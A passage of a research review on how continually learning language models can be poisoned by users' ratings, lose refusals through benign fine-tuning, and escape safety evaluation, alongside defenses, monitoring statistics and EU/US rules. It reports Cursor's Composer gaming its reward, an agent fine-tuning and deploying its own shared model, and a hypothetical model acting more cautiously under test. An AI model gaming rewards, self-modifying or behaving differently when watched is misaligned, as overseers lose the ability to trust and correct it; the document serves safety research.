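Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest waiting for several independent confirmations before training on a claim, and keeping it in an erasable memory until then. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of repeating a particular false claim. The chance that three independent sources all repeat it is 0.1%, but if two of them copy the first, it is still 10%. The program would have to trace where each source got its information, and nobody has tested this on a model that keeps learning.

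### False facts through votes

An attacker can plant a false claim in a model even if it doesn't train on users' messages. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The attacker got the model to state a falsehood some of the time and upvoted those answers. The developer then trained the model on everyone's ratings, without a surprise gate.

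The main tests trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them supplied by the attacker. Given a choice between a true and a false statement about invented creatures, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

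Ordinary users' ratings did little to offset the false ones. With 100 poisoned examples among about 10,000 others, the model still chose fake financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share because they all push the weights in the same direction. Ratings of answers about other subjects don't reverse that change. A developer therefore can't assume that having many honest users will protect a shared model.

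The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual dose, it mostly returned to its earlier answers about the creatures and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a habit that a model already has than to replace something it knows. A second training method also had a much smaller effect than the first.

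### What happened with Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the most famous chatbot corrupted by its users, but little is public about how it learned. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 messages, some of them racist. The company had advertised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft later blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

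Many of the offensive posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words. Microsoft has not made clear whether it built in that ability or Tay learned it from users. Other posts were Tay's own replies, including one that denied the Holocaust. Tay is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but these posts don't establish that users' messages changed any weights. Repeating a sentence requires no training, and stored conversations might explain some of Tay's own replies.

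### Larger models and wider effects

The experiments with poisoned streams used small models and short claims with one subject and one answer. Customers also send opinions, instructions and long arguments, which are harder to check and may affect a model differently. Metales and Grabenheinrich both work at the same company, caaise, and compared their system with simplified versions of its rivals. They published their code and saved results, so other researchers can check the work. The basic problem doesn't depend on model size, since the arithmetic at the start of this section applies to any model that knows the right answer. But size could affect how easily a model learns a false claim that passes the gate.

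Large models can learn falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents per false fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). The model later used 450°F in code it wrote for a smart oven. It usually stuck to such claims when another model argued against them for four turns, or when the researchers told it that its training had included something false. It held claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, less firmly.

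This is far more than one customer could send in a few messages. It resembles the output of a coordinated campaign, or of a system that writes many training examples about each surprising claim. Varied examples help a model use a true fact in new situations, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents did the same for false ones.

Surprising text can also affect answers beyond its own subject. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. In three families of models, this spillover was common when the model had given the key word a probability below 0.001 before training (a surprise above 6.9 nats) and rare when the probability was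 higher. A gate with a high surprise threshold would therefore select the texts most likely to spill over.

The spillover was strongest in questions on the same theme, which may be why a regression test on unrelated facts misses it. Sun and colleagues reduced it by 50% to 95% with two methods. One rewrites the text to introduce the surprising idea in smaller steps, and the other discards the largest weight changes from each update. The models still learned the original text, so these methods would limit the side effects of a false claim but would not stop a model from learning it.

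## What the updates do to safety training

An update can also have side effects on a model's refusals, because safety training adjusts the same weights that carry facts, grammar and style. A later update on a recipe or a tax question changes those weights again and can undo some of that training.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

A small shift in the weights can change refusals a lot while barely affecting ordinary answers. Suppose that after a harmful request, a model's score for refusing is 3 higher than its score for complying, so it complies about 5% of the time. If an update on harmless text lowers the refusal score by 1 on every prompt, the model complies 12% of the time, and a second such update raises that to 27%. On an ordinary question, where the helpful answer already leads by 6, the two updates together only reduce the chance of a needless refusal from 0.25% to 0.03%,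 which customers wouldn't notice.

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions and answers, and both became less safe. The damage was generally greater with larger learning rates and smaller batches, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. This is a bad sign for a model that updates on one surprising message, since that is a batch of one. Safeguards against malware and fraud were among those that weakened most.

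The choice of examples also matters. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Luxi He and colleagues selected a set of harmless examples that raised GPT-3.5's harmful-compliance rate from under 20% to over 70%. An openly harmful set of the same size raised it less.

Newer models have the same weakness. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, raised the share of harmful requests that a Llama 3 model fulfilled to 75.4%. In two other versions, which had fulfilled none beforehand, the share rose to 85.7% and 59.6%. The same training did much less damage to the models' performance on science questions and news, which the researchers had also taught them.

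*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers an explanation. A refusal is nearly the same short text whatever the request, so learning to refuse resembles fitting an outlier, which a network learns and overwrites easily. In one test, training on a fixed refusal behaved much like training on any other fixed sentence. More elaborate safety training may not fix this. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods, including one that teaches the model to reason about why it should refuse, on three models. No method avoided concentrating refusals in a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping the behaviour easy to correct.

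### Choosing examples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether the size of an example's gradient predicts how much training on it damages safety. They computed the gradient norm on the original model for each example in Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They trained separate copies of the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest norms, the 3,000 closest to the median, or 3,000 chosen at random, with all other training settings the same. An automated classifier then judged each copy's answers to 520 harmful requests.

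| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful-compliance rate | Qwen2.5 7B, basin score | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful-compliance rate | Llama 3.1 8B, basin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| High gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |

The order is the same for both models. With 520 requests, a rate near 15% varies by about 1.6 points by chance, so the differences are probably real. But even the moderate examples nearly tripled Qwen's rate.

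The basin score measures how much a model's weights can change before it stops refusing. ShengYun Peng and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 under the name VISAGE, found that safe models sit in a region of possible weight settings, which they called a safety basin. To compute the score, researchers shift the weights by various amounts in random directions (100 of them in this study) and measure the harmful-compliance rate after each shift:

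basin score = average of (100 − harmful-compliance rate in %).

The average excludes shifts after which the model fulfils every harmful request. If four shifts give fulfilment rates of 2%, 2%, 6% and 90%, the average is 25% and the score is 75.

Peng and colleagues described the basin as flat inside, with safety collapsing suddenly at the edge. If so, a model could move most of the way to the edge over many updates while its harmful-compliance rate hardly changed. The rates in the table suggest a gentler slope, since even the high-gradient models refused most harmful requests. The score also comes from random directions, and the edge may be closer in the direction that training moves the weights.

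Bach and colleagues suspect that high-gradient examples pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, the way it behaved before safety training. Earlier researchers proposed that each set of training data exerts a pull,

pull ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's divergence from it.

Safety training uses far less data than the general training before it, so under this theory further training tends to undo the safety training. The measurements are consistent with this. Qwen ended up closer to its pretrained version after training on high-gradient examples than after training on moderate ones (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18), and further from its safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). Llama showed the same pattern.

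A simpler explanation may be that Dolly's short answers resemble ordinary text more than they resemble a chatbot's long ones. The researchers also checked whether large gradients point towards the pretrained weights. They found weak to moderate correlations in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

### What this implies for a surprise gate

A surprise gate favours inputs with high loss, which tend to have large gradients. When Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples, loss and gradient size rose together:

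| | Low gradients | Moderate gradients | High gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Mean loss (nats per token) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Mean length of answer (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

Judging by these averages, a gate at TLM's threshold of 3 nats would admit mostly high-gradient examples. A surprise gate would therefore plausibly select the harmless inputs that weaken refusals most.

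However, Bach and colleagues didn't test a surprise gate, and many of their high-gradient examples were surprising because of the format of the answer. About 44% were classification tasks or questions about a supplied text, which Dolly answers in a few words and the model would have answered at much greater length. A customer's message about a new prime minister is surprising because of its content, so it may affect refusals differently. Gradient size also partly reflects answer length, since opposing gradients cancel out more in a long answer.

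No published experiment appears to measure what a surprise gate does to refusals. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested their gated learner on false claims, and Choi tested Autolearn on science passages. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that a large gap between a model's initial refusal and a harmless target answer can weaken safety, but that the size of the gap alone barely predicts the damage (a rank correlation of 0.10).

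A surprise gate would also skip the model's own refusals, just as it skips familiar facts, so nothing in the stream would reinforce them as other updates weaken them.

### Training on the prompt alone

Some designs, such as TLM, train on a user's question before answering it. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested how this affects refusals. They had seven models take a few gradient steps on each of 50 harmful requests before answering it. The requests contained no tricks, and the training text included no harmful answers. They reset the weights after each request.

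The researchers sampled ten answers to each request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer. With LoRA, the average share of such requests across models rose from 4% to 17%. The largest models changed less. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights went from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 with 32 billion never rose above its original 2%.

The 17% average appears to be calculated from each model's result at whichever number of steps did it the most harm, so it is higher than the average would be at any single number of steps. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, for example, went from 0% to 16% after one step but was at only 2% after five. The test used 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. Still, the result shows that training on a question can weaken refusals in smaller models even when the text contains nothing about how to answer.

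Since these updates were temporary, the experiment doesn't show whether the damage would accumulate. People who try to remove a model's safeguards through its updates can do much more damage.

### Replaying the safety training

Losing refusals is a form of catastrophic forgetting, so Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tried remedies from continual learning. They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on harmless data for one of three tasks. Plain fine-tuning on film reviews left a harmful-compliance rate of only 6.2%, but maths and code did far more damage:

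| Method | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

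DER stores some of the safety examples with the scores the safety-trained model gave each possible token. During later training, it penalises the squared difference between those scores and the current model's. The stored scores don't change, so the current model is always compared with the original safety-trained model, however many updates follow.

A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to correct the direction of each update. Let g be the gradient for the new data and s the gradient for the stored examples. If g·s is negative, a step on the new data would raise the loss on the safety examples, so A-GEM replaces g with

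g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s.

With g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns from the new data, but the update no longer conflicts with the safety examples, at least for a small step.

LwF needs no stored examples. It runs the safety-trained model on the new data and keeps the updated model's last internal state close to the safety-trained model's.

These improvements are large, and the methods lose at most 4.4 points on maths and, except for EWC, at most 1.8 on code. But the researchers fine-tuned each model on one task, while a deployed model might go through thousands of updates. DER and A-GEM also need the original safety examples, which a company that adapts somebody else's model may not have.

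DER and A-GEM stored one safety example for every 20 task examples, which adds little compute when training on thousands of examples at once. A learner that updates on single messages might need several safety examples each time. Suppose a gate admits 5% of messages and each update also trains on four stored examples, each the same length as the message. Under the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, the stored examples raise total compute from 1.1 to 1.7 times that of a model that only reads. The stored refusals would also have to bypass the surprise gate.

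The protection can make a model too cautious. In runs where a tenth of the maths training data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of prompts that looked harmful but weren't, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, LwF's harmful-compliance rate jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

### A penalty that depends on risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tighten the restraint only when training looks dangerous. For each batch, a risk score s between 0 and 1 sets the balance between learning and staying close to a reference model:

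loss = (1 − β) × loss on the new data + β × KL divergence from the reference,

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s.

The score can come from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything, or from a second language model that judges the answers. If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, the penalty's weight is 0.14 for a score of 0.05 and 0.82 for a score of 0.9.

Goel and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning raised harmful compliance to about 97%, while the adaptive penalty held it between 2% and 9%. A constant penalty held it between 4% and 14%, so adapting the penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. They report that their method also preserves safety when the data are harmless, but these figures don't show that because they come from training on harmful data. Harmless data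 could be a harder case, because an example that looks safe gets a low score and therefore a weak penalty, even if training on it weakens refusals.

For a surprise-driven learner, the risk score would at least be separate from the surprise signal, so a surprising message wouldn't automatically loosen the restraint. The internal classifier adds little computation. But Goel and colleagues store the reference model's predictions for the whole training set in advance. That isn't possible with live messages, so the learner would have to run the reference model on each message it trained on.

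### Filtering out the damaging examples

Bach and colleagues propose leaving high-gradient examples out of training. Their filter first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch's average, which leaves about 68%. It then computes the gradient norms of the rest and keeps the 20% of the batch whose norms are closest to the median. They tested it with LoRA on four tasks in a row. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate averaged over the four stages.

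| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Moderate-gradient filter | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on less data helped a little, but the filter helped much more. Limiting the size of each gradient step while keeping all the examples only reduced Qwen2.5's rate to 31.2%, so the damage doesn't come from step size alone. In the same four-task test, selecting the examples with the lowest gradients was safer still, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with examples that had moderate gradients.

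The rates behind these averages varied widely between stages and depended on the order of the tasks. In two other task orders, the filtered Llama model's rate was about 1%. A developer can choose the order of training tasks but not the order in which customers send messages.

The filter increased training time by half, but lost learning would be a bigger problem for a surprise-driven learner, because the filter discards the inputs that the gate selects. Using both would leave a middle band of inputs, surprising enough to pass the gate but not surprising enough for the filter to remove. The filter would remove corrections of the model's most confident errors. It also needs a batch to calculate a median, so a learner that updates on single messages would have to compare each one with recent traffic.

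A filter based on the direction of the gradient would conflict less with surprise gating. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares each training example's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe answers. If they point in similar directions, training on the example should make unsafe answers more likely. The researchers removed the worst 20% of Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 training examples. Training on the rest reduced the success of an automated attack by up to 22% compared with training on everything, and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

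This worked better than having a language model judge the examples, probably because many of them contained nothing visibly harmful. Some were arithmetic word problems or records of failed software tools. The judges in the previous section would have the same difficulty, because a true and harmless claim can still weaken a model's refusals when the model trains on it.

Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, which let them score the whole collection in about an hour on eight H100 processors, or roughly 33 examples per second on each. At that speed, a developer could check every message that passed a surprise gate. *DataShield* (2026) avoids gradients by measuring how far an example shifts the model's internal state towards compliance.

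Either filter would need changes for a live model. Reddy and colleagues rank a fixed collection and remove the worst fifth, but a live learner needs a cut-off it can apply to each message as it arrives. They also found that gradient comparisons from one model don't always carry over to another model's answers. A developer might therefore have to recompute the gradients of the unsafe answers as the updates change the weights.

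## Testing and approving a model that keeps changing

A developer who filters updates by their gradients may have to recompute the filter as the weights change, and may have to repeat safety tests for the same reason. A test result applies to the weights the model had during the test. After the next update, the result only shows how a similar model behaved.

### Test results that expire

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that an outside evaluator's report on a frozen model stays accurate until the next version. If the model learns from its users, those users get a series of later models that the evaluator never tested.

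The initiative illustrates the problem with three hypothetical scenarios about CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. In the first, CodeBot learns about attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. In the second, users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so CodeBot gradually stops refusing. In the third, it learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously during tests than with customers.

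The first two scenarios need only ordinary training on what customers send. The third is more speculative, because a model that never trains on its tests is unlikely to learn to behave differently during them. But a model with a surprise gate might train on them by accident, since safety testers write unusual prompts, which are likely to open the gate. The initiative and Chan both warn that a model may adapt to tests that become part of its training. A developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but this shows only how the model behaves now, not how it will behave after training on next week's messages.

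Documents about the model go out of date too. A model card describes one version, and a name such as GPT-4-0613 identifies one set of weights. A developer could number every update but would know little about how each version behaves. Auditors would need continuing rather than one-time access to the weights and training data.

Investigating an incident also becomes harder, because the weights that gave a harmful answer may no longer exist. If the developer has saved every version, an investigator can test the middle one, then the middle of the half in which the behaviour appeared, and so on. Among 1,000 versions, this finds the responsible update in about ten rounds, provided that a single update caused the change. If the harmful behaviour built up over hundreds of updates, the search finds only the update at which it crossed the test's threshold.

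### How many prompts a check needs

Suppose the released model fulfils 1% of harmful test requests, and the developer wants to know whether updates have doubled that rate. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 2%. The number of test prompts is then roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790,

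where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. Out of 800 requests, the original model would fulfil 8 on average and the damaged one 16, so the developer would set the alarm at 13.

Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% with the same error rates takes about 16,000 prompts. The developer should therefore compare each version with the released model to catch slow drift.

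If the developer repeats the 800-prompt check every five minutes, with fresh prompts each time, it will run 288 checks a day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, that means about 14 false alarms a day even if the model never gets worse. If every alarm triggered a rollback, the system would discard that many harmless updates. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a day at 5% would require a stricter alarm threshold, and each check would then need more than 2,200 prompts to be as likely to detect a real decline.

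A sequential test makes better use of the data by carrying evidence from one check to the next. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a common version, keeps a running score. Each harmful request that the model fulfils adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, and each one it refuses adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.01. If the score falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. The score tends to fall when the harmful-compliance rate is 1% and rises by an average of 0.0039 per prompt when the rate is 2%.

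If the alarm is set at a score of 10, standard approximations give about one false alarm per 9 million prompts. At 800 prompts every five minutes, that is one every five to six weeks instead of 14 a day. The test takes about 2,400 prompts on average to detect a lasting rise to 2%, which is three checks, or 15 minutes. Without the reset to zero, months of good results would push the score so low that a later rise would take a very long time to trigger the alarm.

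A sequential test still can't detect kinds of harm that its prompts don't cover. A developer would also want to track flattery, factual accuracy and much else, and tracking 20 such measures would raise the false alarm rate back to about one every two days. Testing a single shared model also takes 230,000 prompts a day.

Private copies multiply the amount of testing needed. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would create 720,000 new versions a day, and checking each with 800 prompts would take 576 million prompts. She says current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually, and that developers also can't keep repeating the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behavior.

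### Who approves an update

The amount of testing required depends on how often customers receive new weights, which can be less often than the system collects lessons. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer approves | What undoes a bad update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live updates to the model | The learning rule, but no particular version | Restoring a saved copy, which also discards later lessons | Customers use each version before anyone has tested it |
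| Live updates in a removable adapter | The base model and the learning rule | Removing the adapter | Removal discards everything the adapter has learned |
| Updates collected and released as a version | Each version | Going back to the previous version | Lessons reach customers hours or weeks late |
| Frozen weights with retrieval | The model, and possibly each document | Deleting the document | The model gains information but few new skills |

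A removable adapter makes recovery simple, but it doesn't make the live model better tested, because customers use the base model and the adapter together. Retrieval is the easiest approach to correct. The Oxford initiative likens deleting a bad document to fixing a reference, and removing a bad lesson from the weights to brain surgery. Behaviour can still change even when the weights are frozen, as it did for the coding agents that became less safe after reading their own notes, but a person can read those notes.

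A surprise gate could work with the third arrangement if it only stored surprising inputs for later training, as in Mouchon's Surprise-Gated Memory. The developer would then test the retrained model before releasing it.

Cursor already releases frequent, tested versions of its coding models, though without a surprise gate. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In a simplified version of its reward that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

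0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. In September 2025, it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted 28% more of those it made.

Cursor updates Composer, its larger coding model, as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and it releases the new weights only if there is no significant regression. In live comparisons of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Both figures come from Cursor and measure usefulness. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any test of refusals.

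Composer also learned ways to avoid penalties during training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward.

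Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get past real users than simulated tests, because real users want working code. This is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less reassuring for a general chatbot, since many of GPT-4o's users rated the flattering version highly. Testing is still manageable on this release schedule. With about five versions a day, a check at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about once every four days, which is rare enough that people could investigate each one.

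An approval rule also needs technical enforcement. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which one open model ran both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. Researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version, so future copies of the agent would also run on the changed model.

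Agents proposed updating the model more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application itself. They were less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it. In further tests, Irregular showed that a model updated this way could reproduce sensitive information from its training data, and that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. The researchers had given the agent every permission it needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that restrict access. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change the model at all and whether the resulting model may be deployed.

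### Limits on distance, and a file that doesn't change

One of the Oxford initiative's proposals is a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within some distance of the version that passed the tests, and to be retested if it goes further. The developer would have to measure this distance from a fixed version, since measuring from a moving one wouldn't limit the total drift. Choosing a distance that guarantees anything about the model's behaviour is harder.

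Take a harmful request that the released model fulfils 1% of the time and the updated model 2% of the time. If the only difference is this choice between refusing and complying, the KL divergence between the two is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) = 0.003 nats.

If such requests make up 1% of the text on which the developer compares the models, the average divergence rises by 0.00003 nats. An increase that small would stay under any limit loose enough to let the model learn anything. The developer would need a separate limit for harmful requests, and checking it would be close to running the safety test again.

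Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, limit how far each weight can move. They start from models released in quantised form, with each weight rounded to save space. With four bits per weight, the file stores one of 16 codes for each weight and a scale shared by a block of weights. If three neighbouring stored values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so a weight can move within that interval without changing its code.

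The method uses this room to store new knowledge. It computes

served weight = stored value + M × tanh(trained amount),

where M is no larger than the distance to the nearer edge of the interval. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training can't push the weight out. Rounding the served weights again, with the original scales, returns the codes in the released file. The update sits in a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model exactly.

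Liu and colleagues checked this on every weight they had constrained, up to 24 billion in one model. In two cases, a single weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval at the sixth update of a long run. The method can therefore roll back updates very reliably, and an auditor can verify that the original file is intact.

Keeping every weight inside its interval doesn't keep the model's behaviour the same, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the released model's test results still apply. The updated models answered 78% to 88% of a set of obscure questions that the released models had got wrong, so billions of tiny changes clearly add up. They can also do damage. Over a cycle of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, with 8.2 of them lost after the first update. In another experiment, the researchers took an update that had gone badly wrong and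 moved every weight back inside its interval. The model's perplexity was still about 2 million, so it could barely predict text.

The room for further updates also runs out. In one run of six updates to a model with 8 billion weights, the score for newly taught material fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last, although the model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. Rounding the updated weights to new codes makes more room but lowers scores on general tests by an average of 0.8 points. It also creates a new release, which Liu and colleagues treat as one the developer must declare and measure.

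### Logs, separate parts and internal monitoring

An update log would record what the model learned and when. For a surprise-gated model, a useful entry would contain the message, its surprisal, the gate's decision and the weight change. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. If a model has 200 LoRA adapter blocks of 65,536 weights each, one update is about 26 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so an update every five minutes adds 7.5 gigabytes a day. Privacy could be a harder problem, since customers may not want a developer to keep every message that surprised its model. A log makes it possible to search for a bad update, but it doesn't prevent harm.

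Another proposal is to separate the parts of the network responsible for safe behaviour and freeze them while the rest learns. Chan connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of belief, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but hardly changes those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. She asks whether a network could have a module for core beliefs that never changes.

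Ordinary language models have no such division. Even if a developer managed to freeze all the weights involved in refusals, the parts that kept learning could change the inputs to those weights, and the model might no longer recognise a harmful request.

A cleaner separation is a second, frozen model that screens the main model's answers. Its weights stay as the developer tested them, but the answers it judges will change as the main model learns, so its accuracy could still fall. Chan lists such classifiers among the existing tools that might still work. She also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and this remains a valid test after the laws change. For a chatbot, a tester could check that it still refuses a harmful request after the request is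 reworded. Chan adds that nobody has applied either tool to continual learning, and that they probably won't be enough.

Internal monitoring would look for changes inside the network instead of in its answers. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, a program could check those 50 after every update without sampling from an endless range of prompts. The Oxford initiative hopes this would be faster than testing behaviour and might reveal a weakening refusal mechanism while the model still passes its tests.

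So far this is a research proposal. Existing methods apply to a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to tell whether a feature keeps its function after a million updates. A feature could also remain while the rest of the network stops using it. Until methods for tracking these changes exist, a developer can use internal checks as an additional warning but would still need to test the model's behaviour.

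### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act has a specific rule for systems that keep learning, but it covers only high-risk ones, such as tools that rank job applicants. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's text, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

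Under Article 43(4), a change to a continuously learning system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at that point. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs affect its future inputs, and to have measures to deal with any feedback loops that remain.

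Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment tools, carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. The company that designs the learning rule would therefore also judge whether its plan for future changes is good enough.

These rules have little practical effect yet. The definitions have applied since February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and Article 43 falls under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, postponed the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements for them, including Article 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated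 products. The official text on EUR-Lex leaves Article 43(4) unchanged and requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

A provider of a surprise-gated system could describe the threshold, the maximum size of an update, the tests and the rollback rule in advance, but not what the model will learn, which depends on what users send. It is unclear whether a plan for the process is enough. The exemption covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider would probably have to state how far measures such as accuracy could move. A sensible plan might include an automatic stop when the system leaves that range.

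*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, shows that the boundary is unclear even for routine retraining. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company regularly retrains its recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this case as ambiguous. It also notes that a provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that a broader definition leaves more room for later changes.

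The rule does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that isn't a high-risk system. Such a chatbot has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later versions with. If another company turns the chatbot into a tool that filters job applicants, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Updates to the underlying model, which the company doesn't control, could then make its assessment outdated. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the company documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

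In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Under the agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify.

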